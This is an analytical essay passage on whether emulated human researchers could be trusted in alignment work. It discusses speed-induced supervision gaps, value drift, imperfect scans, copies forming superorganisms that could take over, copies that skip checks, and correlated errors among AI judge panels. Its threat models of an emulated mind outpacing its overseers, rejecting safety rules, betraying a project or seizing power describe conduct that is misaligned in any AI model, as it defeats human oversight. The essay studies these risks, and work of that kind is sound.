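An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would also find it almost impossible to keep up relationships with people outside. A colleague crossing the room at 1.4 metres a second would appear to her to move at 1.4 millimetres a second. She could ask him a question, go for a long simulated walk, and come back before he had finished the first clause of his answer. Her affection for him might survive this for a while. But ordinary friendship consists largely of small responses, such as a smile or a look of disapproval, and each would seem to her to take most of an hour. Byrnes's Approval Reward would have to depend mostly on memories of friends she had last talked to properly centuries earlier by her own clock, in a brain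 that forgets at the usual human rate.

The natural remedy is to give her company at her own speed. A dozen emulated colleagues could argue with her, notice that she seemed depressed, and tell her when she was being unfair. This would probably help her sanity a great deal, but it would do less to keep her values from changing, because the group would be small and cut off, and its members would mostly seek one another's approval. If their values drifted together, each would find the others' agreement reassuring. A larger society of emulations would add another pressure. *If Uploads Come First*, an early paper by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that fast and cheap replication could once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force, leaving most uploads with values that suit rapid reproduction. Companions with those values would approve of different things than her old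 friends did.

The delay in supervision is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose her supervisors check on her every T hours and need R hours to decide how to respond to anything they find. At k times human speed, she can go on with a mistake, or a plan, for up to k(T + R) hours of her own time before they act. With a daily check and an hour's discussion, k = 1,000 gives 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. To check on her once in each of her weeks, they would have to do it every ten minutes, day and night, and would have only those ten minutes to read a week's work.

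Suppose that, while her supervisor is away for the night, she starts to think the project's safety rules are obstructing something important. At ordinary speed, he might notice on Tuesday that she seemed impatient, ask her about it, and persuade her otherwise or take her off the project. At 1,000 times the speed, she has the doubt soon after he leaves the building and spends 333 days on it. By the time he returns, she has made up her mind, answered every objection she could think of, and perhaps reorganised her work around her conclusion. She may also be right. He has a few minutes to judge a position she has held for most of a year, and if he wants a longer discussion, a week will pass for her before it ends.

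Colleagues check that someone reports honestly by repeating the work, but that works no better here, because a person with a body would need about a year to redo one night of the emulation's research. Her supervisors would be wise to pause her whenever they sleep or fall behind. But if she runs for only one minute in every hundred, her average speed is ten times human speed, which removes much of the reason for speeding her up. The speed that lets people consult emulations cheaply and often also reduces how much of their work anyone outside can follow.

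### How much people change in one lifetime

Whether centuries would change her is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have some evidence about how people change over decades. One of the longest studies, *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016), followed up a sample of 1,208 people in Scotland whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics at about age 14. At 77, the participants rated themselves on the same characteristics, and someone who knew each of them well rated them too. The researchers combined the six ratings into a single factor they called dependability, which is close to what psychologists mean by conscientiousness and to what the emulation's colleagues want from her.

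The simple correlations showed no significant stability over the 63 years in dependability or any of the six characteristics. A more complex model that allowed for differences between raters did show some stability in steadiness of mood. Ability appeared much more stable. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, tested 131 people from the same sample, whose scores on a reading test at 77 correlated 0.72 with their scores on an intelligence test at 11. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first score predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it.

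A person's intelligence seems to last longer than her character, but much of that difference comes from how the two are measured. If character really didn't last, that would be bad news for anyone who hopes to rely on an emulation's motives for centuries. An intelligence test gives much the same result whoever administers it. But one set of dependability ratings came from teachers, and the other from the participants in old age and their friends or relatives, and these raters may have meant different things by the same words. Noisy measures shrink a correlation. If half the variation in each set of ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest that a sample of 174 can distinguish from zero.

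The sample had also shrunk. *Personality and Other Lifelong Influences on Older‐Age Health and Wellbeing* reports that the researchers found 634 of the original members alive and living in Britain, and that 174 took part. Dependable people may be more likely to reach 77 and to return a long questionnaire. If so, the participants were more alike than the original group, which would weaken the correlation further. Fourteen is also a young age to start from, whereas the researcher was presumably an adult when she died, past most of the upheavals of growing up.

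Studies of adults' values are closer to her case and suggest slow change. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used one long-running panel of 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and another that represented the German population. They found that values keep developing in adulthood, contrary to what most researchers had assumed, though more slowly than earlier in life. Few other studies can confirm this. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which draws on 11 years of data, found only a handful of studies that had followed the same adults over time. Most lasted between three months and three years, and the two longest it describes, both German, lasted 18 and 26 years.

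The direction of change matters as much as the amount. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* cites a review by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which older people cared more about others' welfare, tradition and security, and less about their own power and success. The finding comes from comparing people of different ages at one time, and those people also grew up in different periods, so the emulation's colleagues can't assume that living for extra centuries would change her in the same way. The causes of change that Schwartz proposes are also hard to apply to an emulation. He mentions upheavals such as war and economic crisis, the physical decline that comes with age, and events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. An emulation without a body escapes physical decline and may never marry or retire, so she may lack some of the things that change people,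 including whatever makes them gentler. She has also just woken up as software, a life event on which nobody has data.

All these studies are also limited as evidence about trust, because a correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a group became more ruthless by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect. The emulation's colleagues care about whether she would still refuse to falsify a result, not how she ranks against other people.

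No human data reach beyond one lifetime, and more precise studies of ordinary lives would not change that. In one invented example, people's scores on some value correlate 0.99 with their scores a year later, and the small changes compound. The correlation falls to 0.53 after 63 years (0.99 to the power of 63) and to practically zero after 1,000. In a second invented example, half the variation between people never changes and the other half fades by 4.3% a year. The correlation after 63 years is again 0.53, but after 1,000 years it is still 0.50. A study that measured people only at the beginning and end of the 63 years could not tell the two patterns apart. Measurements in between would help to separate them, but couldn't show that differences which had lasted for sixty years would last for six hundred.

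A cautious team could keep speed multiplied by calendar time below about sixty years, a span that people have at least been observed to live through. That would allow a six-year project at ten times human speed, or 22 days at 1,000 times. Even this limit is generous, because the people in these studies spent those decades with bodies and among neighbours who lived at the same pace, and the emulation would have neither from the start of the fast run.

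## Inexact copies and gaps filled by machine learning

A real scan would miss details, and the engineers would have to fill the gaps. The emulation would then be partly the dead researcher and partly what the engineers had filled in.

Colleagues of a scanned person know only how her original brain behaved. They can use that knowledge to predict an emulation's behaviour only where the same mechanisms produce it, so the emulation's human origin is a reason to trust it only where those mechanisms were copied. Suppose she always admitted her mistakes because hiding them made her feel ill. An emulation with the circuitry behind that feeling will admit its mistakes too. If the scan missed that circuitry and engineers trained a replacement on the sort of thing she used to say, the emulation will probably admit the kinds of mistake that appeared in the training data, but nobody can say what it will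 do about a new kind.

### What a scan leaves out

Scanning records a brain's state, meaning which neurons connect, through which synapses, and how strongly. The rules for how that state changes have to come from other experiments, because one set of images of a dead brain cannot show how the brain would have changed.

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the rules governing neurons and synapses are harder to find for longer timescales. Neuroscientists have known for decades how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and form and disappear over days and weeks. These slower changes depend on gene activity and protein production, which the usual models leave out. The well-understood rules therefore cover roughly the next few seconds of a person's life but none of her learning.

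Even the recorded state of the brain may be incomplete, because electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but not which receptor proteins sit in it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a 2023 dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040. In it, the researcher known as davidad, who proposed the plan, is about 70% confident that proteins in neurons' membranes will be an obstacle. He gives about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will be one.

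Zanichelli and colleagues describe a worm experiment that shows how misleading a wiring diagram can be. The worm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Researchers activated neurons in its head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because some signalling happens outside synapses.

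### Training a substitute

The essay that calls emulation research net harmful accepts that a true emulation would be mostly aligned, but expects engineers to lose that advantage while building one. Some mechanisms will be too hard to observe directly. Engineers can replace each of these with an adjustable component and use recordings of brain activity and human behavior to train it until the whole system works. Many different components would make the system work, and only one of them is the one in a human brain, so training is much more likely to find one of the others. Each gap filled this way makes the system more capable but less like a person.

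The author imagines a near-emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, as its inhuman way of learning leads it towards a more alien kind of intelligence. A short test would miss this. Suppose, to invent a number, that the substitute parts have a 99.9% chance of making no lasting difference in any 30 seconds. The chance of getting through a five-minute conversation without one would be 99%, but it would fall to 38% for an eight-hour day and to under 1% for a 40-hour week.

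That calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every error as independent and permanent. Brains recover from many small disturbances, such as a bad night's sleep. Errors in the rules for learning are more worrying because they alter how the brain recovers.

The cost of filling a gap depends on what the engineers train the replacement component to match. They could fit it to measurements of real neurons, each recording a cell's type, its state, its inputs and its state some hours later, so that every measurement constrains the mechanism itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many a team would need. These figures are loose guesses, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed costings. Training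 the component on the system's overall performance instead would presumably cost far less, and a team short of money would find that hard to resist.

The dialogue considers the same choice. Its host asks about training a giant network to predict brain activity, much as a language model predicts the next word. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI worries that such a network might match the brain's inputs and outputs but work differently inside, and so behave unpredictably in new situations. Davidad mostly agrees. He thinks neural recordings are slightly better training data than text because they carry more information about whatever generates the behaviour, but a network trained on them could still generalise wrongly. He would rather collect data on the physical structure that determines all the brain's information processing. A team with that data could deduce what the brain would do in a new situation,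 instead of extrapolating from its past activity.

Davidad's plan is less purely deductive than this sounds. Asked how he would spend a billion dollars, he lists a machine-learning team that would learn to turn a detailed map of a brain into equations for its activity. The net-harm essay could fairly count this as a gap filled by training. However, the team could check what it had learned against living tissue. Davidad suggests using organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and see whether the model built from the scan reproduces the recording. This would catch many errors in the general rules. But an organoid can't make promises or be tempted to break them, so even a perfect match would leave her colleagues' main question open.

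Sandberg, who also took part, asks whether the project would produce human-like systems or merely "humanish" ones, which look and behave much like people but work differently. He expects the question to be fairly easy to resolve, because a team that got close to success could test whether the emulation's responses have the same causes as a living brain's. He also appeals to a principle he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the simplest way to fake many things is to be them. This is more convincing for a component that has to match a neuron under every condition the experimenters can devise, which leaves little room to be anything but a good model of that neuron, than for one that only has to match a few thousand hours of conversation. Some comparisons with a living brain will also be impossible, because scanning destroyed the only brain that could show why the researcher responded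 as she did.

### Copies that cannot learn, or learn wrongly

A team could also leave the worst gap unfilled by copying the brain's electrical activity and holding the synapses fixed. The host of the dialogue says such an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. Davidad says uploads made by any process he knows of would probably have this problem.

A frozen copy has the advantage that its values would hardly drift. Its supervisors could start it from the same state every morning, and it would hold no grudge about the day before. But it would also forget any promise it made. If they asked it to keep a result confidential, it might sincerely agree and forget within an hour. It might also lose its good character sooner than that, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects a frozen emulation to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

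Readers of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* disagreed about what such a copy could do. One guessed that if a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad were scanned just before the exam, the frozen upload would do about as well in it as the medallist. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the figuring out during the months of practice beforehand. On this view, a frozen copy of a great physicist would know a lot of string theory but could not write the next groundbreaking paper. Alignment research is presumably more like writing that paper than taking the exam.

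Davidad reports that Yudkowsky considers uploads that cannot learn useless for reducing the risk of extinction. Davidad is undecided because of the factored cognition hypothesis, which says that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces, each of which somebody can handle without knowing the whole. If it is true, thousands of short sessions with an uploaded researcher who cannot learn might add up to real progress. But her honesty would make only her own few minutes of work trustworthy. Whoever divided up the problem and decided which of her notes to pass on would set the project's aims.

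So the team will want to restore learning, probably with approximate rules. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the likely result to chronic drug use. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion and benzodiazepines impair memory formation, but neither makes a person incoherent. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might likewise be recognisable but have a different personality and less control of its emotions. Bigger mistakes might make it effectively drunk or insane.

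The insane emulation would be easier to deal with than a slightly altered one, because everybody would notice the problem. A slightly altered emulation could pass any interview on the first morning, since she would have all her old memories and the faulty rules would not yet have changed much, but those rules would affect what she learned afterwards. Six months later her colleagues might find her colder and put it down to grief, or to the strangeness of being software. They could not tell whether the change was an understandable reaction or an engineering fault, whereas with an exact copy they could at least be sure that the original would have changed in the same way.

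Speed makes accurate copying harder too. The same assessment estimates that one emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that it could reach perhaps five times human speed. At 100 times, passing signals between the chips would use up all the time available for each calculation step. Nobody could run the full model of the researcher at 1,000 times human speed on hardware like that. The engineers would have to train a smaller network to imitate her, a method AI developers call distillation. The assessment says distillation could probably capture the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but expresses much less confidence about how her beliefs would develop over months or years. Her supervisors might not realise that they had replaced most of her in order to speed her up.

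### What laboratories have reproduced so far

Scientists don't agree on what would make an emulation good enough, according to Brown, a researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT. The experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues review used quite different tests.

| Model | What it reproduced | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, a simulated worm (2024) | Zigzag crawling guided by chemicals | Electrical recordings from five neurons, brain-wide patterns of activity, and movement |
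| Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms (2024) | Up to about 20 seconds of neural activity | Training on the first half of the recordings and predicting the second |
| Part of a young zebrafish's brainstem (2024) | How strongly groups of neurons respond to eye position | Recordings from 20 fish |
| simZFish, a simulated young zebrafish (2024) | Swimming to hold its position in moving water | Real fish's behaviour and brain activity, then a robot in natural surroundings |
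| A network trained on video of one zebrafish's brain (2025) | The next moments of activity across most of the brain | Unused stretches of the recording, and one task left out of training |

BAAIWorm is the closest of these to an emulation, because it models the cells in detail and gives them a body and surroundings to respond to. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its makers adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than measuring every synapse. So researchers are already filling gaps this way even in the simplest animal that anyone has seriously tried to emulate.

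The brainstem model is the best support for davidad's hope of predicting activity from structure. It used about 3,000 neurons reconstructed from a single zebrafish, and their wiring correctly predicted how responses were distributed in other fish. But this result concerns what zebrafish have in common, so it is of limited help to the researcher's colleagues, who want to know whether a copy of her keeps what was distinctive about her.

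simZFish is a warning about judging by behaviour. Its control system does not reproduce individual neurons at all. Each unit stands for the average activity of a whole population, and the designers worked out the connections from recordings and behaviour, without a wiring diagram. The robot still held its place in a current using vision alone. Anyone who watched it from the bank could easily have overestimated how much of a fish was inside.

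The networks trained on recordings quickly lose accuracy as they predict further ahead from past activity. On the task left out of its training, the zebrafish network predicted one step ahead better than it predicted later steps. The worm results imply that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A team trying to predict one woman's brain over several years could not add data in this way, because it would have only one brain to record.

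Work on fruit flies has progressed fastest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fly brains, and models based on them have predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026, Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's brain connected to a simulated body. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint on digital suffering, describes it as the first complete biological wiring diagram to drive a body in this way. *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026) reposts promotional text, apparently about the same demonstration, which claims that a mouse is now a question "of scale, not of kind". Movement alone can't support that claim, as simZFish shows. Emulating a mouse would also require learning rules that nobody has yet worked out, and emulating a person would depend on them even more.

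A better test came up in the 2023 dialogue, which is to teach a worm where to forage, upload it, and see whether the upload remembers. This would check whether a copy preserves something that one individual learned. Worms differ enough to make the test meaningful, since 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can vary between two worms of the same age. None of the five models in the table has been tested this way. Failing would be a very bad sign for emulating people, though passing would not come close to showing that an emulated person kept her scruples.

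Mammals are much further off. The largest dense reconstruction of a mouse's brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest from a human brain is about the same size, and human proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, guesses that a first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s, and says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* adds that he seems to have in mind a frozen model of a generic brain, not a copy of a particular person's.

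### Four degrees of fidelity

For an exact emulation of the researcher, her whole record counts as evidence, at least until it meets conditions that she never met.

An emulation with gaps filled by machine learning keeps whatever lies outside them, and the location of the gaps matters more than their size. A poor substitute for the visual areas might make the emulated person clumsy, while one for the Steering Subsystem, where Byrnes locates the innate social drives, might remove her sympathy but leave her knowledge and charm intact. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. On Byrnes's division, more than 90% of the brain lies outside the Steering Subsystem, so a model could in principle meet that threshold with no Steering Subsystem at all.

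A network trained on recordings of a person's brain learns the patterns her mind produced while it was being recorded. It could reveal things her words would hide, such as how angry she was while being polite. Her colleagues therefore have some reason to trust its predictions in situations like those recorded, but little reason to think that anything in the network cares about what she cared about, because her drives shaped the data without becoming part of the network.

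A language model trained on human text preserves the least of any one person's mind. It has absorbed much of the moral teaching that Millidge thinks matters most, but it learned from millions of writers at once, so no individual's conduct could be evidence that it is trustworthy.

This ranking measures how much evidence carries over from a human life, not how safe each mind would be. A nearly exact copy of a brilliant woman, lacking only her sympathy, would rank second but might be the most dangerous of the four. Her colleagues would be unusually slow to suspect it, because it would know their names and share her sense of humor.

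### Parts of a brain before a whole one

The net-harm essay's main objection is that dangerous intermediate versions would come before whole brain emulation. A team able to copy a whole brain would already have been able to copy parts of one. The essay uses "partial emulation" for anything that captures part of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI developers are better placed than anyone to turn partial emulations into more capable systems. Solving 5% to 95% of the problems would therefore be quite bad, and a research programme is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

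Secrecy might help, but the author doubts that a project this large could avoid leaks for the many years it would take. Copying a brain without understanding it might also help, if it were possible, but the team would need partial models to test its methods. The essay also cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that employs a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

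The author admits that little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. The argument is therefore a forecast with no track record. The 2026 assessment reaches a much milder conclusion, that spending $100 million on emulation would probably bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Both could be right, because the estimate covers research that will mostly achieve little, while the essay is about a project that comes close to succeeding.

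Byrnes agrees that an organisation set up to build true human emulations would probably do harm, but he defends one part of the work, the mapping of whole brains' wiring. He thinks the danger is that someone will learn how the cortex figures out new things. The cortex is fairly uniform, so small studies have already revealed most of what a wiring map could show about it. He expects the benefit to come from studying the Steering Subsystem, a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Specialists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate they would need centuries to finish. A complete map wouldn't identify the cells responsible for compassion, he says, but it would help researchers decide where to look.

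Byrnes's opponent is unpersuaded, partly because plenty of people have promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little acceleration, with bad results, and funders could not tell in advance which promises were sound. The opponent allows that research on innate drives alone is probably safe and worth someone's time, but expects it to fail because it avoids the question of how a mind that can rewrite itself would keep its aims, and answering that may require the dangerous knowledge. Byrnes replies that nobody solves this problem for the next generation of humans either, since people try to give their children good dispositions and then have to let them decide.

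Byrnes has the stronger argument on the narrow point about maps, if he is right that there is little left to learn from the cortex. But his description of the brain makes the wider worry more serious. A uniform learning system is easier to work out from samples than a few thousand idiosyncratic clusters of cells, so without a special effort, researchers will probably be able to reproduce human learning well before human sympathy. The first powerful program to come out of emulation research would then have the researcher's brilliance without the sympathy that made her colleagues trust her.

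## Many copies of the same person

Suppose the engineers avoid that outcome, and the emulation has the researcher's sympathy as well as her brilliance. They can then make ten thousand copies of it, each as good as the original. The first emulation took years of work, but each further copy needs only a computer to run on.

Each copy individually deserves as much trust as the original, since nothing distinguishes them at the moment of copying. But her colleagues will be relying on a whole workforce of copies, and identical people can go wrong together in ways that different people rarely do.

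Suppose there is a 5% chance that she has a hidden flaw that would lead her to betray the project under enough pressure. Among ten thousand different people, each with the same chance, about 500 would have such a flaw. Some betrayal would be practically certain, but about 9,500 people could notice it and object. With ten thousand copies of her under the same pressure, there is a 95% chance of no betrayal and a 5% chance that every copy takes part. The expected number of traitors is 500 either way. Copying her makes betrayal much less likely, but leaves nobody on the project who would want to stop it if it happened.

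### How copies might come to act as one

Copies can all make the same choice without working together. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would push them towards working together. Even if nobody set out to build one, competition could produce what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group, so that it acts as one agent.

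Shulman starts from how cheaply an owner can make and delete copies. People do their best work for only part of the day. If the researcher is sharpest at ten on a Tuesday morning, her employer can save her state at that moment, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete each copy when it finishes. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. He expects larger gains from education. An employer could teach a million copies by different methods, use those who learned best as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest.

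All this works much better if the copies agree to it. Emulations who care mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion, whereas members of a superorganism would accept it. Shulman believes some people already have suitable views, and cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks she would survive the machine might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might fear deletion but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a selfish person has a reason to make her copies care about one another. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she won't want either to cheat the other.

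As long as skilled emulations earn more than their hardware costs, owners will make more of them, until wages fall to roughly the cost of the hardware. At that point even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and emulations who insist on surviving can no longer afford to run. A government could forbid the practice, but if economies double every few weeks, as Shulman thinks possible, a country that allowed it would soon outgrow one that didn't.

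Shulman argues that war would also favor superorganisms. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members on captured hardware and regard the loss as routine. He concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some form of global government controlled the competition.

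Regular deletion would also deal with the value drift that made a fast emulation hard to trust, because no copy would run long enough for her values to change much. Trusting her would then depend on which moment her employer saved. An employer choosing by output might well pick an hour when she was impatient to finish and not much worried about safety, and her copies would start in that mood on each of a million working days.

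### A perfect police force

Shulman infers from this that a government that could copy one loyal person billions of times would have an army, a civil service and a police force that all agreed. It could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Such a force might enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, or it might maintain an appalling and permanent tyranny. Tyrants with human soldiers have to worry that they will refuse an order, but a tyrant with copies would know in advance whether they would obey. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also warns that a clan of copies from a single upload could take over, by economic means or by hacking.

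The same reliability might solve problems that human diplomats cannot. Suppose two hostile states want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will let in the other's inspectors. In Shulman's scheme, each state supplies copies of someone it trusts, and the two sets of copies inspect both countries together. They run inside a program whose code everyone can read, and they can send out only short, public messages. Afterwards their supervisors reset them to the version saved before the inspection, so they remember no secrets that either side could use in an attack. States that can make and enforce agreements like this could also limit competition among emulations. Without such limits, competition might force every group to adopt changes that raise productivity but risk causing insanity or altering values.

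The treaty works only if the copied inspectors are honest, so somebody must already have found a trustworthy person to copy. Shulman accepts this and suggests choosing and shaping the first emulations carefully, so that any superorganisms that follow have decent values. He calls his paper a very brief sketch.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about uploads in the 1990s, thought the paper went wrong in several places. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he divides it into a general argument that evolution favours superorganisms and a particular argument that emulations make them easy to create.

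Hanson responds to the general argument by denying that a mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it. He suspects Shulman of picturing them as a small file that every part of a large system could easily share. He thinks parts that adapt to different circumstances will probably develop different values too, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. This is a good objection to that picture, but Shulman's proposal doesn't depend on the picture, because he would copy the whole mind and delete each copy before it had time to diverge.

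Hanson objects that this proposal would stifle innovation. If one copy spends a year on chip design and another spends it on contract law, there may be no way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps returning to one template has to find a single person who is tolerable at everything, and she may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also thinks that because genes and culture have long been fitting human minds for loyal teams, making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

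He also denies that groups need shared values to coordinate. Property rights, contracts and trade let people with different aims work together, and he thinks they would bring most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could even agree, before being copied, that the copy would start with certain resources and that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it. This would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson expects that to take much less selection than devotion to a group would. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

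His last objection is that successful systems seem to enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it in large ones. Teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and a single brain is more unified than a family. So even if copying made it easier to share values, he would expect somewhat larger loyal groups but nothing close to one that spanned the world.

A commenter on Hanson's post added that copies can form a superorganism only if they put the group first. Copies who each put their own survival first will still fight over the last computer, even though their values are identical.

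Copies may also be able to act together without loyalty. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Exact copies can reason that they will both make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in games where everyone faces the same choices and payoffs, exact copies who reason this way will settle on whichever shared plan is best for all of them.

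The guarantee weakens quickly as the copies diverge and multiply. Suppose that whenever one player changes plan, each other player has a chance b of changing too. A group of n can then fall short of its best shared outcome by up to 1 − b^(n−1) of the range between the best and worst payoffs. With b at 99%, that is 1% for two players and 63% for a hundred. The same researchers tested the idea on nine AI models. Six always betrayed when told that the other player was 0% similar and always cooperated at 100%, but two betrayed even at 100%. One of those two never cooperated, while the other cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and then stopped as the figure rose further. Cooperation was much harder to get with more than two players. These results don't show what people would do, but they suggest that being identical doesn't guarantee cooperation, and that copies who have lived apart may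 act together less reliably than Shulman's argument requires.

Hanson's argument about scale is the stronger one. He is less convincing about war, since it is hard to imagine a contract that would make self-interested people accept a 90% chance of death. In a note added to the post, he also concedes that all the workers in some range of tasks would naturally be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it a bit easier to agree on values. *The Age of Em*, his later book about a society of emulations, describes employers who copy whole teams and delete most of the copies after a short task. The concession matters a great deal to the researcher's colleagues, because an alignment project staffed entirely by copies of the researcher fits that description. Those copies could do a lot of harm without ever forming a world-spanning superorganism.

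### Selection without a change of mind

Copies can also change as a population while every individual stays the same. Suppose the copies have spent some time on different jobs, and 1% of them have picked up the habit of skipping the final check on their results. They finish sooner, so managers order more copies of them, and their numbers grow 10% faster in each cycle of copying than everyone else's. After n cycles their share of the workforce is

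0.01 × 1.1ⁿ / (0.01 × 1.1ⁿ + 0.99).

This reaches one half when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2, so they are a majority after 49 cycles. If a cycle takes a week, this happens in less than a year. After 25 cycles they make up only about 10% of the workforce, so a supervisor might not worry about them, but by the hundredth cycle they make up more than 99%.

The supervisor could ask every copy whether she had changed her mind about checking results since the counting began, and each could honestly say no. Comparing a careful copy with her own saved state wouldn't reveal the change either. The supervisor would have to count the copies of each kind to see it. These counts also matter outside the office if every copy has a vote.

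A smaller advantage only delays the result. At 1% per cycle, the careless copies would need 462 cycles to become a majority. This happens even though the careful copies were there first and in far greater numbers. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns more generally that good traits which evolved in the past may not survive selection under new conditions.

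Selection could just as easily favour carefulness if managers rewarded it. But they can see at once how fast a copy works, while a skipped check stays invisible until something fails, which in alignment research may be too late. Hanson's contracts, under which a copy agrees that her life ends when she can't pay for her hardware, wouldn't help, because they would peacefully remove the copies who take longer because they check their work. The managers could avoid the problem by running only copies of the researcher as she was on her first morning, but they would then lose everything that later copies had learned, and the managers of a rival project might not accept that loss.

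### Ten reviewers and one reviewer ten times

Copying one person could easily supply the reviewers the project will need, but the copies may all miss the same flaws. Suppose a good reviewer misses a fatal flaw in a proposed alignment method 10% of the time. If ten reviewers err independently, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases (0.1¹⁰). Ten identical copies, given the same document under the same conditions, may all miss it one time in ten.

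The copies might do better than that, depending on why the researcher misses flaws. If she sometimes loses concentration, different copies will lose it on different pages and can catch one another's slips. But they will all share any blind spot she has. Suppose 8% of flaws are of a kind she never sees, and she misses about 2% of the others through inattention. Her overall miss rate is still about 10%. Ten copies would catch almost all the flaws she misses through inattention, but even a thousand more would catch none of the 8%.

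The usual reason for trusting large groups is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are each right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voting in secret does not make voters independent in this sense. People who never speak to each other can still make the same errors because they saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. Copies of one person share every cause of error from before the copying, so separating them would stop them persuading one another but would not make their errors independent.

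In statistics, k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of φ count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent reviewers. Ten reviewers therefore count as ten if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. In the example with the blind spot, the copies' errors correlate at 0.78, so the ten copies count as roughly 1.2 independent reviewers.

Nobody can measure how often emulated people would make the same mistakes, but researchers have measured this for AI models, which companies often use in panels to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.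 At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect with ten other judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models from different companies on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. A manager who always chooses the best available reviewer to copy may therefore be giving up variety even before making the copies.

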